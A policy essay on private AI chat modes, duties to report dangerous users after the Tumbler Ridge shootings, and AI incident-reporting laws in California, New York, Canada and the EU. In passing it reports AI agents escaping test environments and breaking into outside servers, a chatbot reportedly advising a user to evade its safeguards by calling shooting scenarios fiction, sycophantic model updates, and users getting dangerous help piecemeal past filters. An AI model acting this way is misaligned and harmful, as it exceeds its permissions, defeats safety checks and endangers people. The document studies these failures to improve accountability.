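**Tests outside live use.** Meta can test a copy of the model on invented conversations, and a regulator or researcher can do the same in Incognito Chat, without compromising anyone's privacy. A tester might play a man in debt who grows more desperate over two hundred messages, then record when the model stops suggesting help.

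Such tests can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens to real users, who will say things no tester thought of. Outsiders also have limited access. Meta has committed to releasing the system's programs to eligible researchers, but it keeps the models and their hidden instructions private, which are the parts an investigator would most want to examine after a suicide.

An enclave could in principle release safety totals, such as the number of conversations last week in which a classifier detected talk of suicide, and the number in which the model then offered help. Meta already exports counts of requests and errors from Incognito Chat's enclaves, and it treats these counts as safe because they contain no user data. But its white paper describes no public count of safety events, and the current design hides each classifier's decisions from Meta.

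Even a total could expose a user if Meta could read it every few seconds on a server with one active user, because any change would come from that user. To prevent this, the system would have to combine results from many enclaves before releasing anything, wait until it had a large enough batch, and perhaps add random noise. The counting program would need to appear in the public log so that outsiders could confirm that it released only totals. Somebody would also have to define the events and check the classifier against test conversations, since the count would include only what the classifier detects. If the classifier improved, the count could rise even as the system became safer.

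Anonymity would also limit what the counts could measure. The enclave has no record of which account it is serving, so its counts could not distinguish fifty troubled users from one who came back fifty times. They would also leave out whatever happened after a session. A total might show that the model had offered a crisis line 10,000 times, but not how many people called it or how many later died.

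### No knowledge, no liability

Critics of sealed chatbots start with how a chatbot differs from a messaging service. When two people exchange encrypted messages, they write the words and the company delivers them. In Incognito Chat, Meta's own product writes half the conversation. Christakis and Swire describe this as a new accountability gap, in which the provider produces content it cannot inspect.

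When the provider can't read conversations, it also loses knowledge that other people rely on. It will seldom have grounds to refer a dangerous user to the police, and a law that requires it to report incidents it becomes aware of may rarely apply. It will have less evidence for finding and correcting unusual failures, which could leave the product less safe for the people who trust it most.

Lawsuits depend on this knowledge as well. Christakis and Swire describe cases against OpenAI and Character Technologies, another chatbot company, whose plaintiffs argue that the provider knew or should have known that its system could cause harm. Careful monitoring of chats creates evidence for such claims, including flagged messages, reviewers' notes and records of what the company decided not to do. A company that cannot read its chats has none of this evidence, a consequence Christakis and Swire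 sum up as "no knowledge, no liability".

That phrase goes a little too far, as they acknowledge. A plaintiff could still argue that the provider *should* have known about the fault, perhaps because its own tests had revealed it or researchers had warned of it. But the plaintiff would also have to show what the chatbot wrote to a particular person, and the only copy may be gone. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at Surrey University, thinks people's questions to an AI should stay private but sees a risk that nobody will be accountable for the answers. The BBC report that quotes him, republished by Adom Online as *WhatsApp launches totally private ‘incognito’ conversations with its AI chatbot*, raises the concern that it could become impossible to find out whether someone's chats had led to a death.

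A provider may therefore gain from not knowing what its chats contain, whatever its reasons for sealing them. Suppose one company reads its chats, catches 99 dangerous failures and misses one, while a competitor seals its chats and catches none. The first company could face the stronger lawsuit. Courts and regulators reward the competitor if they penalise only what a provider knew.

### Replies to the objection

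One reply is to hold the company responsible for the design. It still chooses the model, the classifiers and the threshold at which they act, and a regulator could examine those choices before release without reading anyone's chats. Christakis and Swire think accountability for sealed systems could work only if it moved to this stage.

The reply is sound, but it requires more openness than Meta now offers, since outside researchers cannot access the models or their hidden instructions. The public log could help because it is meant to hold a dated fingerprint of each version of the model and its instructions. If the law required Meta to keep the matching copies, an investigator could identify the versions in service on the night a man died and test them on similar conversations. The investigator still wouldn't have the man's own words, but might show that those versions often failed people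 in his position.

Defenders of encryption also argue that other evidence remains. Since the 1990s, police have warned that encryption stops them from reading what suspects write, a problem they call "going dark". Swire, Kenesa Ahmad and Michael Specter reply that investigators have never had so much other material, including location records, lists of contacts and cloud backups. This argument answers the police better than it answers someone investigating an AI incident. For example, location data may show that a suspect was outside his business partner's house, but not whether a chatbot encouraged him to go there.

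The third reply is that forcing a provider to keep every conversation readable would be disproportionate. Most sealed conversations are of no interest to any investigator, so the rule would expose everyone in order to catch a few. It would also create a store of secrets for thieves and governments to target. This is a strong argument against banning sealed chats, but a much weaker one against requiring safety counts or pre-release tests, because neither would make anyone's conversation readable.

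Christakis and Swire leave open whether this is a new dispute or the old one about encrypted messages in a new setting. With both AI conversations and messages, a company chooses to encrypt, users choose the service, and alternatives that the provider can read stay on the market. That similarity seems decisive for police access, because the state wants the user's words in either case. Incident reporting is different because the investigator mainly wants to know how the company's product behaved, and a messaging service raises no equivalent question.

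A company that voluntarily makes conversations unreadable to itself may also later reverse that decision. On 8 May 2026, five days before it announced Incognito Chat, Meta withdrew optional end-to-end encryption from Instagram's direct messages. Meta said few people used it, but some outside analysts suspected pressure from police and child-safety groups.

### Incidents that would go unseen

If the man in the invented case had used Incognito Chat, his family would find no conversation on his phone even if they unlocked it, and Meta would have no log to produce. WhatsApp might be able to confirm that he had used the feature. Nobody could establish whether the chatbot had urged him to get help or had gradually begun to agree that his situation was hopeless. Unless he had told someone or saved a copy, a regulator might never learn that a chatbot was involved.

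Threats against other people would also go unreported. The business partner never used the chatbot, so he would not know there was anything to report. Successful misuse would also be hard to detect. A user who talks the model into giving instructions for a weapon has good reason not to report it, and the classifier that failed to stop the answer would not count it either.

The largest loss for safety research may be the ability to detect rare mistakes that affect many people. If a model gave the wrong dose for an unusual combination of medicines once in every 100,000 conversations, a tester could easily miss it, and each patient who fell ill might blame the medicine. A provider with readable logs could search for the combination and find the pattern within a day. Unreadable logs would also hide near misses, such as a dangerous answer that a user happened to ignore.

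Failures that a tester can reproduce, or that a user notices and reports, would remain visible. Sealing conversations mainly hides harms that depend on a particular person's history or that people can recognise only by comparing many conversations.

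## Requiring companies to report dangerous users

A provider that makes its users' conversations unreadable to itself loses the chance to notice a dangerous user. Some politicians instead want the law to require providers to tell the police about dangerous users they notice. In Canada, this idea gained support after the shootings in Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI had noticed the attacker eight months earlier and had not told the police.

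### What OpenAI knew, and when

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge. Osman (2026), in *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the messages referred to gun violence and that employees discussed alerting Canadian police. According to press reports relayed in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, about a dozen people reviewed the account and some of them wanted to alert police, but the company's leaders decided against it. That source is a campaign page of Edelson, a law firm that wants OpenAI to disclose more. Nobody disputes that OpenAI banned the account and did not refer it to police.

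OpenAI's policy was to contact the police only about an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI's vice-president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in the account (O'Leary, 2026). Planning is narrower than risk, since a person can be dangerous for months before choosing a target or a date.

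On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. Six of the eight people she killed were children. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured.

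OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. When the shooter's name became public, the company discovered that she had opened a second account after the ban. Its system for catching banned users who return had missed her.

O'Leary's letter of 26 February describes OpenAI's changes. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. Referral criteria are more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without telling ChatGPT the target, means and timing. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks on the thresholds at which its software flags violence. O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June.

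She dated the work with experts to "several months ago", which suggests that OpenAI had begun loosening its test before the shootings. Her letter doesn't mention any re-examination of accounts that reviewers had judged under the old test. Sam Altman later apologised to the town for the failure to alert police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to the German broadcaster DW.

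### The case for a duty

The argument for requiring reports starts with the lives at stake. Tumbler Ridge is a strong example because most of the loss of privacy had already happened when software scanned the messages and employees read them. The only remaining decision was whether to report what they had found. A duty limited to such cases would not require a provider to read anyone else's conversations.

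A second argument is that the law should set the threshold for reporting, instead of each provider. OpenAI set its own threshold and later revised it. Canadian ministers had to summon its staff to Ottawa to explain its safety protocols. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, concluded that there were "systemic issues" in how the company judged whether a threat was credible and imminent. Another provider could apply a stricter or looser test without telling anyone. Providers also have commercial reasons to refer few people, since users who expect to be reported to the police will confide less. A statute would set one public test, which courts could interpret, much as American courts have defined when therapists must protect potential victims since the *Tarasoff* case in California.

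Both arguments may be weaker than they look in hindsight. Nobody can know whether a call in June 2025 would have prevented an attack the following February. A duty to report only what a provider has noticed also gives it another reason not to look. Requiring providers to search would address this, but it would bring back the loss of privacy that the limited duty is meant to avoid.

### What American law permits

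The Stored Communications Act restricts disclosure of users' communications but makes an exception for emergencies. A provider may give the contents of a user's communications to a government body if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The exception does not require the provider to disclose anything.

The wording suits a user who writes that he is driving to his former partner's house with a gun, but it fits less well with one who has brooded over a grievance for months. A provider that reported cases falling far short of an emergency might violate the Act, and a state law requiring such reports could conflict with the federal one.

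All this assumes that the Act covers chatbots, which OpenAI failed to establish in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. Pfefferkorn thinks it does. She points out that a federal agent relied on the Act when applying for a warrant for a ChatGPT user's records, but concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a template. If the Act does not cover chatbots, neither its ban on disclosure nor the exception applies. Either way, the Act imposes no duty to report.

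### What Canada has proposed

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. Despite the pressure after the Tumbler Ridge shootings, the bill does not require providers to call the police. *Everything All At Once* (Geist, 2026) regards a different provision as the bill's direct response to the shootings. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.

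The bill relies on guidance and public disclosure for police referrals. A new Digital Safety Commission would have to issue guidelines on when a provider "should" notify the RCMP and what information to include. According to the text published by the Parliament of Canada, each provider would also file a digital safety plan setting out its criteria for notifying police, "if any", the number of notifications it had made, and the circumstances of each. The plan may not contain personal information, and the public version must omit the circumstances. The bill does not require providers to search conversations for harmful content. After five years, a review would recommend whether to make notification compulsory.

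If this had been law in June 2025, Canadians could have read OpenAI's threshold before the shootings and objected to it, but OpenAI would still have made the decision alone. The bill's total also includes only the notifications a provider makes, so it would have left out the case that a dozen employees debated and then set aside. The bill allows regulations to add items to the plan, so regulators could fill this gap by asking for the number of accounts that human reviewers considered referring but did not.

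British Columbia's attorney general at the time, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but thought it fell short, according to *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026). The bill is not yet law. In early December it was before a House of Commons committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (howardalaw, 2026).

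### California's PAUSE Act

A California bill, AB 1988, would intrude more on users' conversations but is just as cautious about involving the police. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) analyses the version the committee considered in April. The bill would cover "companion chatbots", a category that can include general systems such as ChatGPT. Operators would have to monitor conversations for "credible crisis expressions", which are statements that reasonably indicate an "intent or desire" to harm oneself or others, judged in context and not by keywords alone.

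After the first such statement, the user receives a warning and the number of a crisis line. If the user makes a second one within 72 hours, the chatbot must stop replying until an employee or agent of the company has read the statement in context, chosen a course of action and written down the reasons. The options include ending the pause, cancelling the account, and "notifying any appropriate contacts or authorities". The company's own published policy determines which option applies, so the bill requires human review but not a police referral.

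In the invented case, the man wrote on two evenings that he would like to hurt his former business partner. The Californian definition might cover this as a desire, and if the evenings were within three days of each other, someone at the company would then have to read what he wrote. The Canadian bill refers to an *intention* to cause death or serious injury, and a court might find that he expressed none. OpenAI's old threshold would probably not have led to a referral either, because he gave no plan or date.

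A provider could not carry out the mandatory human review on a sealed conversation, so the bill might in effect ban sealed companion chatbots in California. The review would also expose many harmless people's worst moments to a stranger. From 2028, operators would send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report on the pauses, with no information that identifies a user.

### Objections to a police duty

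Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, made the main case against compulsory reporting shortly after the shootings. The central distinction in his *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* is between what a chatbot writes and what its user writes. Rules about suicide or medical advice regulate the company's product, but a duty to report dangerous users makes the company watch its customers. If the threshold for reporting is low, people who have done nothing wrong could face police investigations "or worse".

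Geist also doubts that such a duty would stop at chatbots. Companies carry or store almost everything people write, including emails, text messages and documents in the cloud. If a provider must report a violent paragraph that someone types to ChatGPT, it is hard to explain why another company may ignore the same paragraph in a draft email. Unlike an email service, ChatGPT replies and may encourage the writer, which is a good reason to regulate its replies but a weaker reason to report the writer.

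Violent text is also hard to interpret. People write crime novels, research massacres for school, repeat song lyrics and say they could kill their brother without meaning it. Reviewers who discount anything presented as fiction will avoid reporting novelists, but they will also miss people who use fiction to hide their intentions. Van Rootselaar may have been one of them. According to the Canadian Press, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised her to get around its safeguards by calling mass-shooting scenarios fictional or hypothetical.

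Canada already requires internet companies to report child sexual abuse material. Such material is generally illegal to possess, and a reviewer can often recognise it on sight. Violent messages are harder to judge because a reviewer usually has to predict what the writer will do, and careful reviewers can disagree about that, as OpenAI's employees apparently did.

Mistaken referrals also do harm. According to Edelson, OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that too many of them could cause "distress" to young people when officers turned up unannounced. The point is reasonable, particularly for users who are suicidal or have reason to fear the police, although the company had an interest in defending its decision.

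Some critics think even Canada's milder approach goes too far. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* predicts that companies will treat the duty to disclose their criteria as encouragement to hand over private chats that police would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. They might, because a provider that reports zero referrals could look careless after an attack. But the published counts would also show whether referrals were rising, which nobody outside the companies can reliably tell now.

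Geist would require providers to publish their standards for escalating a case and how many disclosures they make to police each year. If the standards proved too strict, the government could develop uniform ones. Bill C-34 largely follows this plan, which improves accountability but would not have guaranteed a call to police about Van Rootselaar.

### Why most alarms would be false

Part of the disagreement comes down to arithmetic. The following figures are illustrative and do not describe any real provider.

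Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot in a year and one in a million is dangerous, so 100 are dangerous. An automated detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 90 dangerous users and about 100,000 harmless ones. Only about one in 1,100 flagged users is dangerous, even though the detector's error rates seem low. Doubling the number of users would double both groups and leave this proportion unchanged.

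No sensible law would send all these names to the police, so company staff would have to review them first. At fifteen minutes per alarm, this would take about 25,000 hours, or a year's work for around a dozen full-time staff. A large company could afford that. Reviewing the alarms accurately would be harder, as the next table shows for three hypothetical teams that review the same alarms.

| Review team | Dangerous users referred, out of 90 | Harmless users referred, out of about 100,000 | Share of referrals that are correct |
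|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps 99% of real cases, passes on 10% of false alarms | 89 | 10,000 | Under 1% |
| Keeps 90% of real cases, passes on 1% of false alarms | 81 | 1,000 | About 7% |
| Keeps 90% of real cases, passes on 0.08% of false alarms | 81 | 80 | About 50% |

A team that refers 90% of the real cases must dismiss more than 99.9% of the false alarms for even half of its referrals to be correct. It must do this from text alone, often without knowing whether the user owns a gun or has a history of violence. The police may know these things, which is an argument for referring more people and letting officers check, but those checks expose harmless users to the police.

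The example may understate false alarms because it counts errors per user rather than per conversation. If software wrongly flagged 0.1% of conversations, and each person had 100 conversations a year, it would flag nearly 10% of harmless users at least once, or more than nine million people, assuming the errors were independent. In other respects, the example may be too pessimistic, because dangerous users could be more common than one in a million, and a provider could combine several signals, such as repeated threats, uploaded photographs of weapons and an earlier ban.

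The right law also depends on how the police respond to reports. The middle team refers about twelve harmless people for every dangerous one. Someone could reasonably accept that ratio if the police responded with a tactful phone call and sometimes prevented a killing. It would be much harder to accept if armed officers arrived at night. A legislature that creates a duty to report should therefore also decide what the police may do with a report and how long they may keep it.

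Penalties would also affect how many users providers report. If a provider faces a large fine for missing a killer and nothing for referring a novelist, its reviewers will behave like the first team in the table. The police would then receive more than 10,000 names, including those of the 89 dangerous users. A law could reduce that pressure by punishing providers only for failing to follow a reasonable process. Geist suggests judging OpenAI by the quality of its procedures and whether it followed them.

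### A referral does not explain the system

If OpenAI had called the RCMP in June 2025, the police would have received Van Rootselaar's name and some of her messages. They would have had good reason to ask whether she had access to guns, but little reason to investigate how ChatGPT had answered her or whether it was answering other people the same way.

Those answers are now central to the lawsuits. A second Mother Jones article, which relies partly on unnamed sources, reports that ChatGPT called her 3D-printed ammunition device "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. If that is right, a safety regulator would want to know which version of the model gave the advice, why its safeguards did not stop it, and whether the fault persists. An incident report could include all of this without naming her, while a police referral could omit those details because its purpose is to help officers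 find one person in time.

A company can report a user to the police and still resist giving information to a regulator. More than eight months after OpenAI went to the RCMP about her, it had gone to court to resist the provincial privacy commissioner's order for documents. Many failures, such as bad medical advice, also involve no dangerous user, so a provider could comply fully with a police-reporting law and never tell a regulator about them.

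## Reporting what the system did and leaving the user out

When a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the fault is in the product, and the company that makes it can often describe the fault without identifying the user. A report could cover which version of the model was running, what it did and which safeguard failed, and leave out the user's own words. On this view, confidentiality and incident reporting hardly conflict, because a regulator who wants to fix the product has little need for the user's private information.

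Two failures from 2025 support this view. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how OpenAI released an update that April that made its GPT-4o model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI thought that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, might have combined badly. In May, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The cause was a change to its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before every chat. Users' chats would show these failures, but to explain them an investigator needs to know what the company changed and when.

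Ezell and colleagues call these causes system factors, because they stay the same whoever is using the system. They also consider contextual factors, such as the task the user set and the material the system read, and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. Nobody can tell whether a system misunderstood a request without knowing what the request was. A report can therefore leave the user out when the cause is a system factor, but perhaps not otherwise. A provider may not know the cause when it files the report.

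### Forms and categories

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) includes a model report form that shows how little a report needs to contain about users. The form has fields for when the incident began, when someone detected it and when it ended, and the reporter marks each date as known, estimated or unknown. Other fields cover the model's name and version, its intended and actual use, the kinds of harm, the number of people affected and the suspected causes. The form requires no one's name except the reporter's and has no field for a transcript.

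Details about users can still get into a report through its free-text boxes. A conscientious employee might enter a user's age, illness and home town in the boxes for how people were using the system at the time and who was affected.

In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) would remove that risk by replacing narrative text with broad categories. Their paper draws on 23 experts and concerns attacks on AI agents, which use tools such as a browser to carry out tasks in many steps. Each category should be broad enough to cover a good number of reports. Otherwise, an unusual combination of categories may point to one person or company, or may disappear when the publisher suppresses small numbers to protect privacy. But if the categories are too broad, a regulator can't distinguish one failure from another.

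Pustozerova and colleagues don't think categories are enough to explain an incident. They also want providers to log the full message history between agent and user, the agent's reasoning, and everything it read, in a form nobody can alter afterwards. They would vary a report's level of detail depending on whether it is for the public, for investigators who want to reproduce the failure, or for a court. Their proposal thus keeps the user out of the published report, but the logs still contain a very complete record of the user.

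Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability in practice. They suggest that regulators may need separate systems, such as a voluntary scheme for sharing lessons and a channel for citizens' complaints that can lead to an audit. Broad categories suit the voluntary scheme, since a count of similar failures can reveal a trend, but an auditor who receives a complaint has to establish what happened to one person.

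Users and their families can also volunteer information that a provider may not disclose. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department in which staff identified most incidents, but patients, relatives and the hospital's risk managers identified others. Automated monitoring also has gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Users who submit their own conversations have chosen to disclose them, but they may also reveal other people's secrets.

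### What the rules require

Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have already written reporting duties for AI companies. The table sets them side by side.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Required contents | Recipient | Who may see the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | That office and the attorney general, who may share it with other officials, but not the public |
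| New York's RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | The same | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | That office and other government bodies, but not the public |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Dates, harm, victims or affected group, chain of events, model and response, with an analysis of the root cause | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Those authorities, under a duty of confidentiality |
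| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | In the Commission's draft template, dates, product and version, what went wrong and the likely cause | National market surveillance authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | Those authorities, under a duty of confidentiality |
| California's SB 243 | None; the report is annual | Every year from 1 July 2027 | Number of crisis referrals shown to users, and the company's protocols on suicide | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention | The public, because the office posts the data online |

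California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, applies to developers of the largest "frontier" models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

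Both laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. Three kinds require actual harm. The first two are the theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the loss of control over a model, and each counts only if it causes death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. The fourth kind requires no actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises the catastrophic risk, but not deception during a test designed to provoke it.

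Neither law requires a report to include conversation text, but a company may include it, or a user's name, without breaking either one. The description only has to be "short and plain". A developer that included half a transcript would probably not break the reporting rule, though it might break a privacy law or its own promises.

The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, though it excludes near misses. The term covers any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to even one death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

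Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models. The details are in the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Pustozerova and colleagues call its commitment on serious incidents the EU's most operationally detailed instrument on reporting. Of all these rules, it comes closest to requiring that a report include the conversation. The root cause analysis must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs. In a case about a chatbot, the inputs are largely what the user wrote, though a summary might satisfy the requirement, and the Code allows companies to redact what other EU law protects.

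Article 73 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medicine, and an ordinary chatbot may not be one. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but later amendments known as the Digital Omnibus delayed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Under the amendments, reports go to the AI Office when one company makes both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. Sidhu and colleagues note that the Commission's template initially collects little information about causes, because companies can add more in later reports. They also note that its section on who was affected focuses on users, so the business partner in the invented case could be left out.

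SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, is the only one of these laws that forbids identifiers outright. It says an annual report "shall not include any identifiers or personal information about users" (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of child-protection bills in September 2026 that include limits on chatbot sessions.

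SB 243 requires operators to report how often their chatbots refer users to a crisis service. This measure is weak because it counts the times the safeguard worked and misses suicidal users the chatbot failed to recognise. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version describes regular independent audits and a count of how often the chatbot itself had brought up suicide, but the final act includes neither. That count would have revealed much more about the product without revealing anything about any individual.

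### Three reports

The next table fills in a shortened version of the form from Sidhu and colleagues for three cases. All the details are invented. In the first, a company tests an agent on a practice network, and the agent escapes and enters another company's server. The second is the death of the man who had talked to a chatbot for seven months. In the third, a user obtains dangerous help a little at a time over many sessions.

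| | Agent leaves its test | The man's death | Help in small pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 March (known) | Seven months before the death (estimated) | Early May (estimated) |
| Detection | 5 March, when the other company complained | Four months after the death, when the family's lawyer wrote | 20 June, during a search of stored logs |
| What the system did | Entered an outside server and copied two files | Stopped showing a crisis number three weeks before the death | Answered 23 requests in 11 sessions that together gave dangerous help |
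| System | Unreleased model, with its tools and permissions | Public chatbot, in three successive versions | Public chatbot, in one version |
| Harm | One company's server; nobody hurt | One death | None known |
| Suspected cause | Wrong network setting; agent mistook the server for part of the exercise | Unknown | Filter judged each session separately |
| Evidence needed to confirm it | The agent's log and the test settings | Possibly excerpts from before and after the change | Possibly the requests and replies, in order |

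The report on the agent needs no user data because employees set the task and no user was involved. The log contains the agent's actions and reasoning, which an investigator can compare with the network settings to see whether the agent detected that it had left the exercise. The copied files might contain personal data, but the report can give their number and type without their contents. Pustozerova and colleagues cite recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and both companies have published accounts of them.

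This is the easiest of the three cases to report, but American law might not require anyone to report it. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below a billion dollars, and the agent may not have deceived its developer. The Code of Practice fits the case better because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

 

The man's death is a harder case. The form shows that the chatbot stopped displaying a crisis number. This is a serious fault, and reporting it reveals little about him. If the number disappeared on the day the company released a new version, the company could check whether it had disappeared for other users too. That might establish the cause of the fault without anyone reading his conversation.

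Suppose there was no new version that day. The safeguard may have weakened because the conversation had grown long. He may have told the chatbot that he had already called the number, or presented his feelings as those of a character in a story. Each explanation calls for a different fix, and choosing between them requires reading what he wrote. The chatbot's replies alone would not be enough, because an answer that looks callous after a plea for help could be reasonable after a question about a novel.

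The investigator would still need only part of the log. A few exchanges from around when the crisis number last appeared, and some from the final weeks, might be enough. His name, his sister's drinking and most of his debts could stay out. So could the threats against his business partner, unless the investigator suspected they had affected how the safeguard worked.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably not require a report of his death, because a chatbot responding badly to one suicidal man is not a catastrophe and hardly amounts to a loss of control by its developer. Under SB 243, the company would include the crisis referrals he saw in an annual total. The EU's rules would require a report even for a single death, but the ten days would start only once the company knew of the incident, which in this example was when it received the lawyer's letter.

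For the user who got help in pieces, a summary can describe the pattern but cannot show why the filter missed it. Perhaps each request was harmless on its own, or perhaps one of them should have set off an alarm and did not. To find out, an investigator has to see the requests in order and know that they came from one account, although a code number can replace the account holder's name. Even without the name, the excerpts need protection because their content would be dangerous to publish. Whether to tell the police about the user is a separate decision. Since no harm has followed, none of the rules clearly requires an incident report.

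Broad categories would fit all three cases but would leave out most of what matters in the last two. The man's death would be recorded as a fatal incident involving a conversational system, with the cause unknown. A hundred such entries about one product would be a good reason to investigate it, but its maker could not learn from them what to change.

### Keeping the evidence for later

Ezell and colleagues separate what a company reports from what it must keep and give to investigators on request. The company first sends a short report without user data. If the cause remains unclear, the investigator asks for the relevant part of the log. Most users' conversations would never leave the company, and the few that did would go to someone with a specific reason to read them.

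The arrangement depends on the log still existing. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short to catch a slow attack. If the same minimum applied to the man's chatbot and the company kept logs no longer than that, it would have only the last two months of his conversation when the lawyer wrote. Most of the part where the chatbot still behaved well might be gone, and an investigator would want that part for comparison.

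Keeping every log longer would help the investigator but reduce other users' privacy. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that collecting less data protects privacy but can make it impossible to trace an incident. A company could limit the loss of privacy by preserving a log only after a safeguard had triggered or somebody had complained. That would have saved the man's log, because the crisis number had appeared in it, but not the log of the user who got help in pieces, whose sessions all looked harmless at the time. If either of them had used a sealed conversation, the company would have had nothing to preserve.

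### Demands that follow an incident

Investigators may later demand information that an incident report did not have to contain. On 14 October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent formal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) first reported the demands in Axios, in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. According to Axios's source, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Each is also more than fifty pages long, whereas an SB 53 report can be just a few sentences.

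Nothing in that account suggests that the FTC asked for users' conversations. The investigation followed scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). An agency can learn a great deal about such incidents from engineers' records and internal messages. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). The source also told Axios that the FTC planned to question executives and send demands to other AI organisations.

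The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers about confidentiality as well as safety. A provider that promised private chats and then put them into incident reports might face trouble from the same agency that wanted to know about the incidents. It could avoid this by telling users in advance when an investigator may see an excerpt, though the ruling against Bradley Heppner suggests that such a notice could weaken a user's claim to privilege.

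The European Commission asked narrower questions. By mid-October, it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems.

A company can answer questions about containment with test plans, network settings and the agents' logs, as in the first of the three reports. If it refused, it could hardly claim to be protecting its users. It might have other grounds for refusing, since some lawyers argue, according to The Next Web, that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing.

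Both inquiries concern failures that are relatively easy to separate from users. An inquiry into why a chatbot had encouraged people's delusions would be a harder test, because the regulator would eventually want to read some of those people's conversations with it.

### The user's secrets and the company's

If a report contains nothing about users, their privacy is no reason to keep it from the public. SB 53 and the RAISE Act nevertheless exempt incident reports from the states' public records laws. On *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page for California's reporting portal, Cal OES invites developers and members of the public to submit reports "confidentially". Confidentiality may protect an employee or a citizen who files a report, but when a company files its own four-part report, it mainly protects the company.

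Under SB 53, the state must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity before passing a report to other officials. Users' privacy is not on the list. The omission makes sense if reports never contain information about users, but the law doesn't forbid companies to include it.

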